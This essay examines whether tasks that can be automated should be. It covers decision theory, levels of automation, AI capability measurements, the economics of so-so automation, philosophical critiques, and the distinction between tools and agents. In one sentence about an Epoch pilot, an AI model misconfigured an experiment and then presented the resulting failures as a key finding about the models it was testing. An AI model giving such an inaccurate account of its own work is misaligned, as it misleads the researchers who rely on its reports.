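# Whether a Task That Can Be Automated Should Be: Tools, Agents and Consent to Being Decided For

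## What it means to automate a task or a decision

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. People have automated weaving, telephone switching and much of the flying of aircraft, and since the middle of the twentieth century they have used computers to automate calculation and clerical work. Software now also makes or influences choices, such as which applicants an employer interviews or which drug a doctor considers. Engineers, philosophers, economists and lawyers have all studied whether people should let a machine do a task just because it can. The question matters most when the machine chooses on someone's behalf rather than only carrying out an instruction.

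### Tasks, automation and augmentation

A task is a piece of work that someone can judge as done well or badly. A job usually consists of several tasks. A hospital pharmacist, for example, checks prescriptions, prepares infusions, answers doctors' questions and explains side effects to patients. If a machine takes over the checking, the pharmacist still has the other tasks to do. Evidence that a machine can do one task is therefore weak evidence that it can do the whole job.

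*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, describes automation as "the independent accomplishment of a function" that a human formerly carried out. This is slightly narrower than common usage, which also includes cases where a machine does part of a function under supervision, or takes on new work that a person would otherwise have done, such as screening posts on a website that has just opened.

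Augmentation means using a machine to help a person who still does the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this kind of help in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model, meaning that it trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and it compared two models, so the figure does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it.

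Whether a tool automates work or augments it depends on how one defines the task. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that they dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step, which augments the work of the researcher whose report contains the chart.

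In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a pharmacist who no longer checks prescriptions by hand may have to monitor the system that does, which requires different skills.

### What it takes to make a decision

Some tasks consist mostly of deciding, and it is not obvious that a machine can do those. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, addresses this doubt by distinguishing two senses of "making a decision". In the narrow sense, it means selecting a course of action, regardless of what led to the selection. Someone who picks a card when a magician says "any card" has made a decision in this sense. In the broad sense, it means investigating the possible courses of action, evaluating them, and selecting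 one on the basis of that evaluation.

With the two senses apart, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, can state the sceptic's objection precisely. Perhaps a computer decides only as a tossed coin decides, by producing a selection with no investigation behind it. His counterexample is a checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel wrote. No program could win at checkers by working through every line of play. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take 10^21 centuries at three choices per nanosecond. His program looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it could reach. In simplified form the score is a weighted sum:

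score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x measures one feature of the position, such as a particular arrangement of pieces, and each w is the weight given to that feature. Over many games, some against itself, the program adjusts the weights and tries other features from a stockpile. It played poorly at first but eventually beat a human champion.

Moor regards a checkers program's choice of move as a clear case of deciding in the broad sense, because the computer analyses the situation, finds the available moves, evaluates them and selects one. People do not usually score positions with a polynomial, but Moor thinks this does not matter, since a person could play that way, only more slowly. He does not require consciousness either, because drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. A sceptic could insist that whoever decides must care how things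 turn out, and the checkers example does not refute that. But a machine's selection affects people in the same way whatever we call it, so Moor's sense is enough for asking whether to rely on that selection.

The sceptic can also reply that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor thinks this confuses the ability to decide, which is competence, with the power to decide, which comes from being in the appropriate situation and having the authority. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, through an election under the Constitution. Voters use a president to make decisions, but the president is still a decision maker. People can give computers power in the same way, and for Moor "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

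Better engineering can make a machine more able to decide, but someone, such as a hospital board, a legislature or a customer who ticks a box, has to grant it the power to do so. That grant can be hard to identify. When a manager approves every recommendation without reading it, the manager keeps the formal power but the system determines the outcome. Moor would judge most grants of power by their consequences, with an exception for decisions about people's basic goals and values.

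He treats ability as something to test, using a machine's record of past decisions and the justifications it can offer for them. How much each counts depends on the kind of decision. Under what he calls clear standards, every decision is either correct or incorrect, and the record is enough. A bettor who keeps picking winning horses doesn't need a theory of racing to show ability. Under fuzzy standards, nobody can count the correct decisions. It may be impossible to say how many "correct" grades a professor has given, for example, so a critic has to look at the reasons for individual grades.

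### Four stages and ten levels

A machine can take over one part of a decision and leave the rest to a person. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

For the degrees, engineers often use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. In the form that Parasuraman and colleagues gave it, the scale runs roughly as follows:

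1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and then informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
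9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it selects that course itself.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

From level 2 to level 4, the computer does more and more of the evaluating, while the person still selects. The step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale. The computer may make the same recommendation at both levels, but if the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only at level 6. In Moor's terms, the machine's ability has stayed the same, but much of the power to decide has moved to it. From level 7 upwards, the person cannot stop the action beforehand, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out.

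A hospital drug order shows how the stages come apart. Suppose a patient has a suspected bacterial infection.

| Stage | People do it | Machines do it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A nurse asks about allergies and a doctor looks up the laboratory results | Software collects allergies, results and current drugs from the patient's record |
| Analysing it | The doctor works out which bacteria are likely and which drugs would be dangerous | Software ranks the likely bacteria and flags the dangers |
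| Selecting an action | The doctor chooses a drug and a dose | Software places the order |
| Carrying it out | A pharmacist prepares the drug and a nurse gives it | A dispensing machine prepares the drug and a programmed pump delivers it |

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that Moor describes, automated the middle of this sequence. The physician supplied the laboratory results and answered questions about the patient's allergies, kidney and liver function and the site of the infection. The program had more than 200 rules, each giving a conclusion to draw or an action to take if certain conditions were met. It used these rules to identify the likely organisms and recommend a treatment. It could also explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, so the physician could check the conclusion without knowing the program's overall record. In a preliminary evaluation,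 experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Acceptability is a looser standard than correctness, but a stricter standard would have been hard to apply because experts disagree about some treatments.

On the ten-level scale, MYCIN's information gathering was close to manual and its analysis was highly automated. Its selection of treatment was at about level 4, and it had no power to carry out the treatment. Another hospital might use software to collect the data and a machine to dispense the drug, but leave the analysis and the choice to a doctor. Both hospitals could truthfully say they had automated part of prescribing, but the patient's treatment would depend on the machine in quite different ways.

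Suppose a hospital moves the selection stage from level 4 to level 6, so that the software's order goes to the pharmacy unless a doctor objects within ten minutes. The software is no more capable than before, but if a busy doctor misses the alert, a prescription that no person chose goes through. Somewhere between those levels, the software changes from a tool that the doctor consults to an agent.

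To decide how far to automate each stage, Parasuraman and colleagues look first at the effects on the people involved: their mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and decline in skill. They then consider the machine's reliability, the risks of its decisions and actions, and the ease of fitting it into the larger system. A machine's ability to perform a stage does not determine how far that stage should be automated. Their model is a guide to design, and most of its criteria concern what happens once a machine is in use.

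### How far feasibility has moved

In 1979 Moor wrote that, for most intellectual activities, nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. For a large class of work, we now know. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), summarising the results in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models can finish tasks that would take a person several working days. METR expresses such results as a time horizon, the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that evaluators estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating task length to each model's chance of completing the task. The horizon has been doubling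 about every 3.6 months.

As a result, asking whether a task can be automated rules out fewer proposals than it used to. When machines could do few tasks, most proposals were infeasible, so nobody had to decide whether the result would be welcome. A hospital in the 1970s hardly needed a policy on letting software place its own orders, because experts rejected a quarter of what the best-known program recommended. As more automations become feasible, people have to choose among them on other grounds, such as who bears the consequences of an error and whether the people affected have agreed.

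The filter still excludes many tasks. A 50% success rate can be useful for code that someone will test and run again, but it would be disastrous for drug orders. Faisal also reports calculations by the investor and author Ramez Naam, who set the threshold at 80% success on real workplace tasks. By that standard, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. METR also asked models to design AI evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The best result, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was borderline, whereas every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier.

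Epoch's tests show a similar unevenness. The leading models in October 2026, Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. On average they met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, since a person would have to revise such work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models under test, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about what those models could do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the newer versions did not meet the employee standard either.

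The pattern fits Moor's contrast between clear and fuzzy standards fairly well. Models have advanced furthest where someone can check the answer, which is also where their ability is easiest to show. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to reach the threshold for automation, and they describe a full score as meaning that "it's fine to automate the task." That may be all anyone needs to know when the task is making a chart for a research report. A full score on drug orders would show that a system has the ability to prescribe, but the hospital would still have to decide whether to give it the power.

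## Whether "can be automated" supports "should be automated"

People who move from "a machine can do this" to "a machine should do this" seldom write out the steps in between. Written out, the feasibility argument goes roughly like this:

1. A machine can do the task as well as a person.
2. The machine costs less.
3. Whatever does a task as well for less ought to do it.
4. So a machine ought to do the task.

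Anyone who accepts lines 1 to 3 has to accept line 4. Lines 1 and 2 are factual, so someone can check them with a trial and a price list. Line 3, the efficiency premise, is about what people ought to do, so no trial of a machine could show that it is true.

The fact that a task can be automated doesn't by itself show that it should be. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually trace it to David Hume. Two partners in a law firm may agree that a program drafts contracts as well as a junior lawyer for a tenth of the price. One wants to buy it, and the other wants to keep giving the work to juniors because that is how they learn. Further tests of the program won't settle their disagreement, which is about how much the training is worth.

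People who argue from feasibility usually have a view about what is worth having, but they often leave it unstated, so a disagreement about values looks like a technical one. The philosopher Hallvard Hodne Sandve makes this complaint about talk of feasibility in general in *Practical philosophy seminar*.

The efficiency premise is sensible for a lot of work. Epoch's researchers probably lose nothing they care about when a model draws a routine chart. But the general argument works only if the premise holds for every task, and it is doubtful in at least three kinds of case.

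### Tasks that people should do, and tasks that nobody should

When a friend's mother dies, a language model can write a condolence letter as warm as most people would manage, in seconds and for almost nothing. If the friend later found out that a model had written it, they might well feel cheated, even though the words were the same, because part of what they valued was that someone had sat down and thought about them. Similarly, a recording plays a sonata better than a pupil does, but it doesn't replace practising, because the pupil wants to be able to play the piece.

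A defender of the efficiency premise can reply that the machine does not do these tasks as well, because the task was to give a grieving friend some thought and the machine's letter does not do that. This reply saves the premise, but "as well" in line 1 now covers everything people value about how the work gets done, which an ordinary capability test does not measure. People have to decide what a task is for before they can say whether a machine can do it. A hospital would face this question if it wanted software to tell patients about serious diagnoses, since some patients want the news quickly and others want a person in the room.

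Other tasks are not worth doing at all. A program might deceive pensioners over the phone as well as a human fraudster, and for less money, but nobody thinks this means it should. Limiting the premise to tasks worth doing would exclude such cases, but people disagree about which tasks those are. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) describes how the call-centre company Teleperformance used AI to watch staff in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The system logged people as idle if they did not use the keyboard or mouse for a set time, and sent managers screenshots of workers who seemed to be eating at their desks or looking at a phone.

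Human supervisors could have done the same monitoring, but few firms would have paid for one to sit in every worker's home. Cheap automation can therefore greatly increase how much of a task gets done, as well as replace the people who do it. If expense was the main thing limiting a bad practice, making it cheaper makes matters worse.

### Who saves and who pays

Even for a worthwhile task, saying that automation "costs less" leaves open whose costs count. In an invented example, a firm replaces the clerks on its phone line with an automated system that solves the same problems and saves the firm 2 euros a call. Callers spend an extra 12 minutes getting through the menus. If they value their time at 15 euros an hour, each call costs them an extra 3 euros. Over 100,000 calls, the firm gains 200,000 euros and the callers lose 300,000. The firm's accounts show a clear success, but the firm and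 its callers together are 100,000 euros worse off.

Competition might prevent this if customers knew how long the wait was before they bought the product, but most people ring a helpline after buying, and they have no other number to try.

Now suppose the menus cost each caller only 1 euro. The total gain is 1 euro a call, and economists would call the change efficient because the firm could compensate its callers and still gain. Unless the firm does compensate them, perhaps through lower prices, the callers still lose. Someone who accepts the efficiency premise when one person bears all the costs and gets all the savings might reasonably reject it here.

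The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation that displaces workers without much improving productivity or service quality. MIT Sloan gives self-checkout and automated phone service as examples. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu explains that these devices cut a firm's costs only a little, so the firm has no reason to hire other workers or raise their pay. A very productive machine also displaces people, but it can lower prices enough to create demand for other work. The invented phone line is worse than a so-so technology because it reduces the total.

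In recent work, Acemoglu and Restrepo explain one way a firm can profit from a technology that makes production less efficient. Some workers earn a "rent", which is pay above what they could get elsewhere. Say a clerk earns 20 euros an hour but could earn, and produce, only 15 in another job. A machine that does the clerk's work costs 17 euros an hour. If the firm replaces the clerk, it saves 3 euros an hour, and the clerk moves to the other job and loses 5. The economy has spent 17 euros on a machine to free labour worth 15, so total output net of costs falls by 2 euros an hour.

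In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups of American workers since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to lost rents, meaning wages above what workers could earn elsewhere. They estimate that the inefficient targeting of jobs with such rents offset 60–90% of the productivity gains from automation. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Study*, an MIT News article, that the analysis covered 500 demographic groups and 49 industries up to 2016. Within affected groups, automation had the largest effects on workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay.

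These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the automation, and they cover a period before the current kind of AI. They show that a firm's decision to automate is poor evidence that the automation is efficient, but they still leave a net gain of 10–40% of what automation could have delivered, so it does not follow that the United States should have automated less across the board. Acemoglu and colleagues see nothing fundamentally wrong with automation, but want more investment in "pro-worker" technology, which makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that their paper never makes clear what "pro-worker" means, though the finding about rents does not depend on the term.

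An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, suggests that benefits and drawbacks can be harder to separate in real customer service than in the phone-line example. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Alibaba gave some of the workers, chosen at random, an AI system that handled chats about standardised problems, less than a tenth of the total. These workers supervised the system, took over when necessary, and handled the other chats themselves.

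Chats became shorter, and the share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week changed little. But ratings fell substantially for the chats that were eligible for AI. Workers who took over could usually rescue a chat when the AI could not solve a technical problem. They did worse when they were brought in because the customer was already frustrated, and put less effort into those chats. Customers with non-standard problems got more of the workers' attention. Overall, service was faster and its quality stayed about the same.

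So the change left some customers worse off while part of the benefit went to others, and an average would hide this. Workers' pay may explain part of the pattern, since Alibaba tied it to quality for the non-standard chats but only to volume for the rest. The AI was also a 2024 system, and a newer one might annoy fewer people. Alibaba extended the AI to all its workers the day after the experiment ended.

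*Customer Service Operations* (2026) notes that people strongly dislike being transferred to an agent who knows nothing about their problem, and will wait longer to avoid it. A firm that measured only time would overlook something its customers care about.

### Critics of "can implies ought"

The efficiency premise at least requires the machine to be good and cheap. Some critics of technology have worried about a cruder principle, that people ought to do whatever they can do. The planning theorist Hasan Ozbekhan put it in the subtitle of his essay *The triumph of technology* (1967): "'can' implies 'ought'". The phrase reverses "ought implies can", a principle philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant, which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. It follows from Kant's principle that a hospital has no duty to treat a disease it cannot treat, but not that it should give every treatment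 it can.

In *The Triumph of Technology*, Ozbekhan proposes that planners establish their norms first and then assess feasibility in light of them. A city that starts by asking what it can automate will list services by technical ease, probably with a chatbot for the housing office near the top. If it starts by asking what tenants need from the housing office, it may still choose the chatbot, or it may find that tenants would rather have the office open on Saturdays. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum later made a similar complaint about computers in particular.

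In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) tries to explain how people come to treat ability as a reason for action. He argues that earlier ethics could treat making things as morally neutral because human works hardly altered nature and their effects stayed close to the act. Modern technology has effects that spread, accumulate and are often irreversible. Its success also creates a need for more technology, since each new artificial environment takes more invention to manage. People come to see themselves as made for this work, and man becomes "the doer of what he can do". Jonas concludes that morality must now apply to making things, mainly through public policy, because the danger comes from what everyone does together. He adds that because our power to act exceeds our power to foresee, ignorance of the long-run consequences is itself a reason for restraint.

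How far this argument applies to automation depends on the case. Jonas had in mind damage to the biosphere, the indefinite extension of life, the control of behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and the genetic redesign of people. A firm that regrets its phone menu can hire clerks again. The argument is stronger if a whole profession automates its work and the people who knew how to do it retire, because going back is then hard. Choosing not to automate also has unforeseeable consequences, and outside the extreme cases Jonas gives little help in comparing them with the consequences of automating.

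Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, was more pessimistic about whether anyone is in a position to choose. His term "technique" covers machines, methods of organisation and the habit of looking for the most efficient means to any end. *The Technological System*, a chapter of the book *Technique and Control*, summarises his view that technique has become autonomous, that each advance creates problems that call for more technique, and that people's values adjust to suit it. The chapter also points out that Ellul plays down the role of governments and firms. For example, the Allied armies' need for artillery calculations in the Second World War drove the early development of the computer. If organisations with purposes and budgets make such choices, it is reasonable to ask whether they choose well.

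### Whether automation is coming anyway

Ellul's view is closer to "what can be done will be done" than to "what can be done ought to be done". It is a prediction, and someone could believe it while thinking the outcome terrible. But people often use it in arguments about what to do, because opposing something nobody can stop seems pointless.

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has published a forthright version. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Their first evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often more than once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly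 identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The essay also cites the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had both developed irrigation, currency and professional armies without any contact.

Barnett and colleagues think societies have been able to hold back nuclear power because it has good substitutes, and human cloning because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Where a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, as nuclear weapons did, they expect attempts to prevent it to fail. They put full automation in this class. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present.

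*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) answers the Mechanize essay point by point. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, even on handcarts. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels for a long time, and became competitive because governments and investors supported it before it was profitable. Drago calls the Mechanize position unfalsifiable, because whenever people successfully hold back a technology, the position's defenders can say that the technology's advantage was not decisive. He also finds it strange that a company would recruit engineers to bring about something it thinks will happen regardless.

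The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because Barnett and colleagues claim only that the outcome is fixed, and they want it sooner. The charge of unfalsifiability is partly fair. "Quick, overwhelming" advantage could be tested if someone specified it beforehand, but the essay mostly applies it to cases whose outcome we already know. Renewable energy is a strong example of steering, though it also fits the essay's claim that people can constrain a technology when a substitute exists. Like Barnett and colleagues, Drago has a commercial interest in the answer, since he co-founded a company that builds AI meant to keep individuals economically useful.

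Even if Barnett and colleagues are right about the long run, their argument is little help to a hospital or a phone company deciding what to do this year. Simultaneous invention is much stronger evidence about when technologies appear than about who uses them and on what terms. Their essay accepts that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology's use. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to a 55-year-old clerk, or to a patient who needs a cure that automated research might find. *Human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what curtails human agency.

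If a particular refusal would change nothing, that counts against making sacrifices for it, but it does not make the result good. Drago adds that people remain responsible for what they do under pressure from incentives. Barnett and colleagues argue that automation is desirable because it would bring abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. That argument is separate from their claim that automation is inevitable.

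### What refusing costs

That separate argument deserves an answer, because refusing to automate can also harm people. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of measuring blood glucose, which once took so much expertise that it was expensive or infeasible for many people with diabetes. Keeping it in expert hands to protect the experts' jobs would have harmed those people. The example also shows that line 1 of the feasibility argument is stronger than it needs to be. For the many people who have no access to a good professional, a machine that is worse than one may still be much better than nothing.

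Automating a decision is harder to justify when it has a moral component, such as a choice between the interests of different patients. In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* (2023), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives seven reasons why people might automate such decisions anyway. He admits that there is no widely accepted mathematical framework for moral reasoning and that systems which learn from human judgements may learn human faults. He pairs each reason with its risks, which depend largely on whether a person can review the decision.

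| Reason to automate | Conitzer's example | Can people review the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A self-driving car has to brake or swerve when a crash happens in front of it | No, there is no time |
| Scale | A system decides which of millions of users see a sensitive advertisement | They can check a sample |
| Complex optimisation | A kidney exchange matches donors with patients | Yes, by comparing the result with a human-made one |
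| Better models of the world | A system predicts the effects of a treatment better than doctors do | Not well, if they cannot understand its reasons |
| Transparency of process | A system that nobody can bribe allocates scarce medical resources | Yes, but the power to overrule it removes some of the benefit |
| Poor human judgement at the time | A program holds back an email from someone who is drunk | Sometimes, if another person can look at it |
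| Economic efficiency | A government health hotline uses AI to handle some of its calls | They can check a sample |

The kidney exchange is probably the strongest example. Finding the largest possible number of transplants is computationally hard, and the exchange may also have to weigh the patients' ages and health. A committee cannot look through all the matchings, because their number grows exponentially. If software draws up a shortlist for the committee, it has already made some of the moral choices by leaving other matchings out. Without the software, people would keep more control, but some patients might go without a kidney that a better matching would have found. Nobody could identify these patients afterwards, so they are easy to overlook.

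In Conitzer's hotline example, he assumes that callers would be better off with a trained person. The government automates only to save money, which it could spend on preventive health education. Using the earlier figures, each call saves 2 euros and costs the caller 3. If every euro spent on prevention brings more than 1.50 euros of benefit, the public as a whole gains. Automation that was wasteful for the firm with the invented phone line might then be worthwhile for the government. But the callers would still be worse off, and some of them would be ill, so the government would also have to consider whether imposing that loss on them is fair.

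Conitzer gives reasons in favour of automation but does not try to show that the benefits outweigh the harms in any of his examples. Several of these reasons also make mistakes harder to catch. For example, when a task is automated because it must be done quickly, no one has time to step in.

### When feasibility creates a duty

Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" helps explain when being able to automate a task might oblige people to automate it. If the principle holds, inability is an excuse, and a new machine can remove that excuse. A hospital already has a duty to protect its patients from dangerous drug combinations. When pharmacists had to remember thousands of combinations, they missed some through nobody's fault. Once affordable software can catch most of them, a hospital that goes without it can no longer say that its staff did everything possible.

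The duty comes from what the hospital owes its patients, and the software is one way to meet it. If a second pharmacist would catch as many errors, the hospital may hire one instead. It may also be enough for the software to warn the pharmacist without being able to cancel an order. The case for a duty to automate is therefore strongest where people would otherwise be seriously harmed and no other affordable method works as well. The firm with the phone line has no such duty, because its clerks already give callers what it owes them.

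The firm did not need a reason to employ clerks when no machine could answer the calls. Now that one can, keeping the clerks is still an option, but it costs 2 euros a call, and the owners, or the customers whose prices cover it, can fairly ask for a reason. The firm has a good one as long as the menus would cost each caller 3 euros. If a better system cut that to 50 cents, the firm would need a different reason to keep the clerks, such as how the change would affect them.

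## What separates a tool from an agent

A tool carries out a choice its user has made or informs one the user will make. An agent selects and takes actions on someone's behalf without that person choosing each one. An automated phone menu is a tool because the caller chooses the billing department by pressing 2, and the menu connects the call. Software that rang the company and settled a disputed bill for the customer would be an agent. The customer would have to care about what it agreed to as well as how long it took.

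People also use "agent" in other senses. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another person, the principal, as a lawyer does for a client. Computer scientists often use a much broader definition from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, such as a thermostat. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares this definition with six others. The legal sense is more useful for someone thinking of handing over a decision, because it draws attention to whose choice takes effect.

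### Five questions and one flat hunt

Five questions help to tell tools and agents apart:

1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who chooses the means?
3. Who carries out the action?
4. Who starts it?
5. Does the user see the choice before it takes effect?

Suppose Marta wants to rent a two-bedroom flat for at most 1,200 euros a month. Here is how the questions apply to five systems she might use.

| What the system does | Goal | Means | Action | Start | Does Marta see the choice first? |
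|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters listings | Marta | Marta | Marta | Marta | Yes |
| Ranks listings | Marta | Both | Marta | Marta | She sees the order, but rarely what is at the bottom |
| Drafts an application | Marta | Both | Software, once she approves | Marta | Yes |
| Negotiates and signs within a budget | Marta | Software | Software | Marta starts the search, software starts each offer | No |
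| Decides unasked that she should move | Software | Software | Software, unless it only makes a suggestion | Software | Only if it asks her |

The filter just applies the conditions that Marta typed in, but the ranking influences her choice more than it seems to. If 400 flats meet her conditions and she has time to read about 20 listings, their order largely determines which ones she considers. She still chooses the flat, but the site drew up the shortlist and may have favoured landlords who pay for prominence.

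The drafting system chooses how to describe Marta's job, her savings and her cat, but nothing reaches the landlord until she approves it, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. The negotiating system can sign a lease for her within its mandate, which is the budget and other limits she has set. It might take a ground-floor flat for 1,190 euros on Monday when she would have waited for something better, and she would find out after the lease was binding.

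The last system has access to her email and bank account. Nobody asked it about housing, but it works out from her train fares and rising rent that she should move. If it gives notice on her current flat and signs for another, it has taken over every part of the decision. If it only sends her a suggestion, she can delete it. In that case the system is more of an agent than the negotiating system on the first and fourth questions and less of one on the third and fifth, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale from tool to agent.

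### Hard cases

Few people feel that a thermostat decides things for them, though it seems to pass most of the tests for an agent. Once the owner sets a temperature, it turns the boiler on and off without first showing anyone what it will do. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) mentions a much earlier self-regulating device, a water clock from about 250 BC in which Ktesibios of Alexandria used a regulator to keep the flow constant.

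A standing bank order is similar. Marta tells her bank to pay her landlord 900 euros on the first of each month, and the bank's computer does so for years without asking again. But she has already chosen the amount, the recipient and the date, so the computer has nothing left to choose. If the landlord raises the rent, it still pays 900 euros.

These two cases show that an agent must both act unattended and have discretion, meaning room to choose after the user has given the instruction. One way to test for discretion is to ask whether two well-made systems could follow the same instruction and do noticeably different things. Two banks would make the same payment, but two flat-hunting systems with the same budget could sign leases on opposite sides of the city. A thermostat that learns when a household is usually out, and lowers the heating at those times, has a little discretion. If it guesses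 wrong, the family comes home to a cold house.

A recommendation feed, by contrast, has a great deal of discretion but seems to do nothing. The person holding the phone does all the scrolling and tapping, but software has picked the handful of videos they see out of millions, and the company that runs it has set the goal, which may be to keep people watching. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen notes that YouTube upgraded its system from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Here the action is showing someone a video. The feed may be best understood as the company's agent, even if the viewer thinks of it as a tool. The same could be true of the site that ranks flats, if landlords pay for their positions.

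Advice can be so reliable that nobody checks it. A navigation app looks like a tool by all five questions, because it shows a route and leaves the driver to turn the wheel. Yet someone who has followed every instruction for years no longer chooses routes. Branwen points out that the more people trust such a system, the less they check it, and that when many drivers obey it, they change the traffic. If the app gives each driver the route that is quickest for them alone, everyone can end up slower. All this can happen without engineers giving the app new powers, because the drivers have changed how they use it.

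### Operating software or delegating to it

Well before language models, computer scientists were arguing about whether people should operate their software directly or delegate to it. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records two conference debates on the question.

Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended what he calls direct manipulation, in which users work with visible controls, can undo their actions and get immediate feedback. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots on a chart of year against popularity. When the user dragged a slider to limit film length or pressed a button to choose a category, the display updated within a tenth of a second, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. In a similar display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd lines turned out to be groups of people brought in on the same day after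 drug raids. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything a person might notice in such displays. Above all, he thought people who can see and predict what a system does will take responsibility for the results.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, replied that computers were becoming too complicated and their users too untrained for everyone to work this way. She described software agents as programs that have information about a user's preferences, act without waiting for instructions, keep running while the user does something else, and adapt as the user's interests change. She said she would want someone else to repair her car even if she had a perfect interface for doing it herself.

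Her group built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell an agent to ask 12 dollars for a U2 album, go no lower than 9, and hold out until close to a two-month deadline. The agent then haggled with buyers or their agents. This is like Marta's negotiating system on a small scale, except that a seller could lose a few dollars at most. Maes deliberately chose applications like this because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that always did the right thing.

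The two were closer than the title suggests. Maes called the approaches complementary and wanted users to be able to bypass an agent. Shneiderman did not object to adaptive software "under the hood", as when a car engine adjusts to the temperature, so long as the driver could still predict what the pedal would do. But he also gave an example against agents, his own autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. A colleague used it to photograph the debate, and most of the pictures came out blurred because the colleague did not know that it focused on whatever was in the centre. Shneiderman divided the blame between himself, the photographer and the manufacturer.

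Maes has turned out to be right about demand. People with no training in programming now ask agents in ordinary language to write programs for them, although Shneiderman in 1997 considered ordinary language a failed way of operating computers. His other concerns have held up better. Many coding agents show the user a plan, ask permission before a risky step and keep a record of what they did, which is roughly what he wanted designers to provide. Maes's restriction of agents to tasks where mistakes do little harm has not lasted. A coding agent with the wrong permissions can delete files that a company needs.

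### Google Maps and "tool AI"

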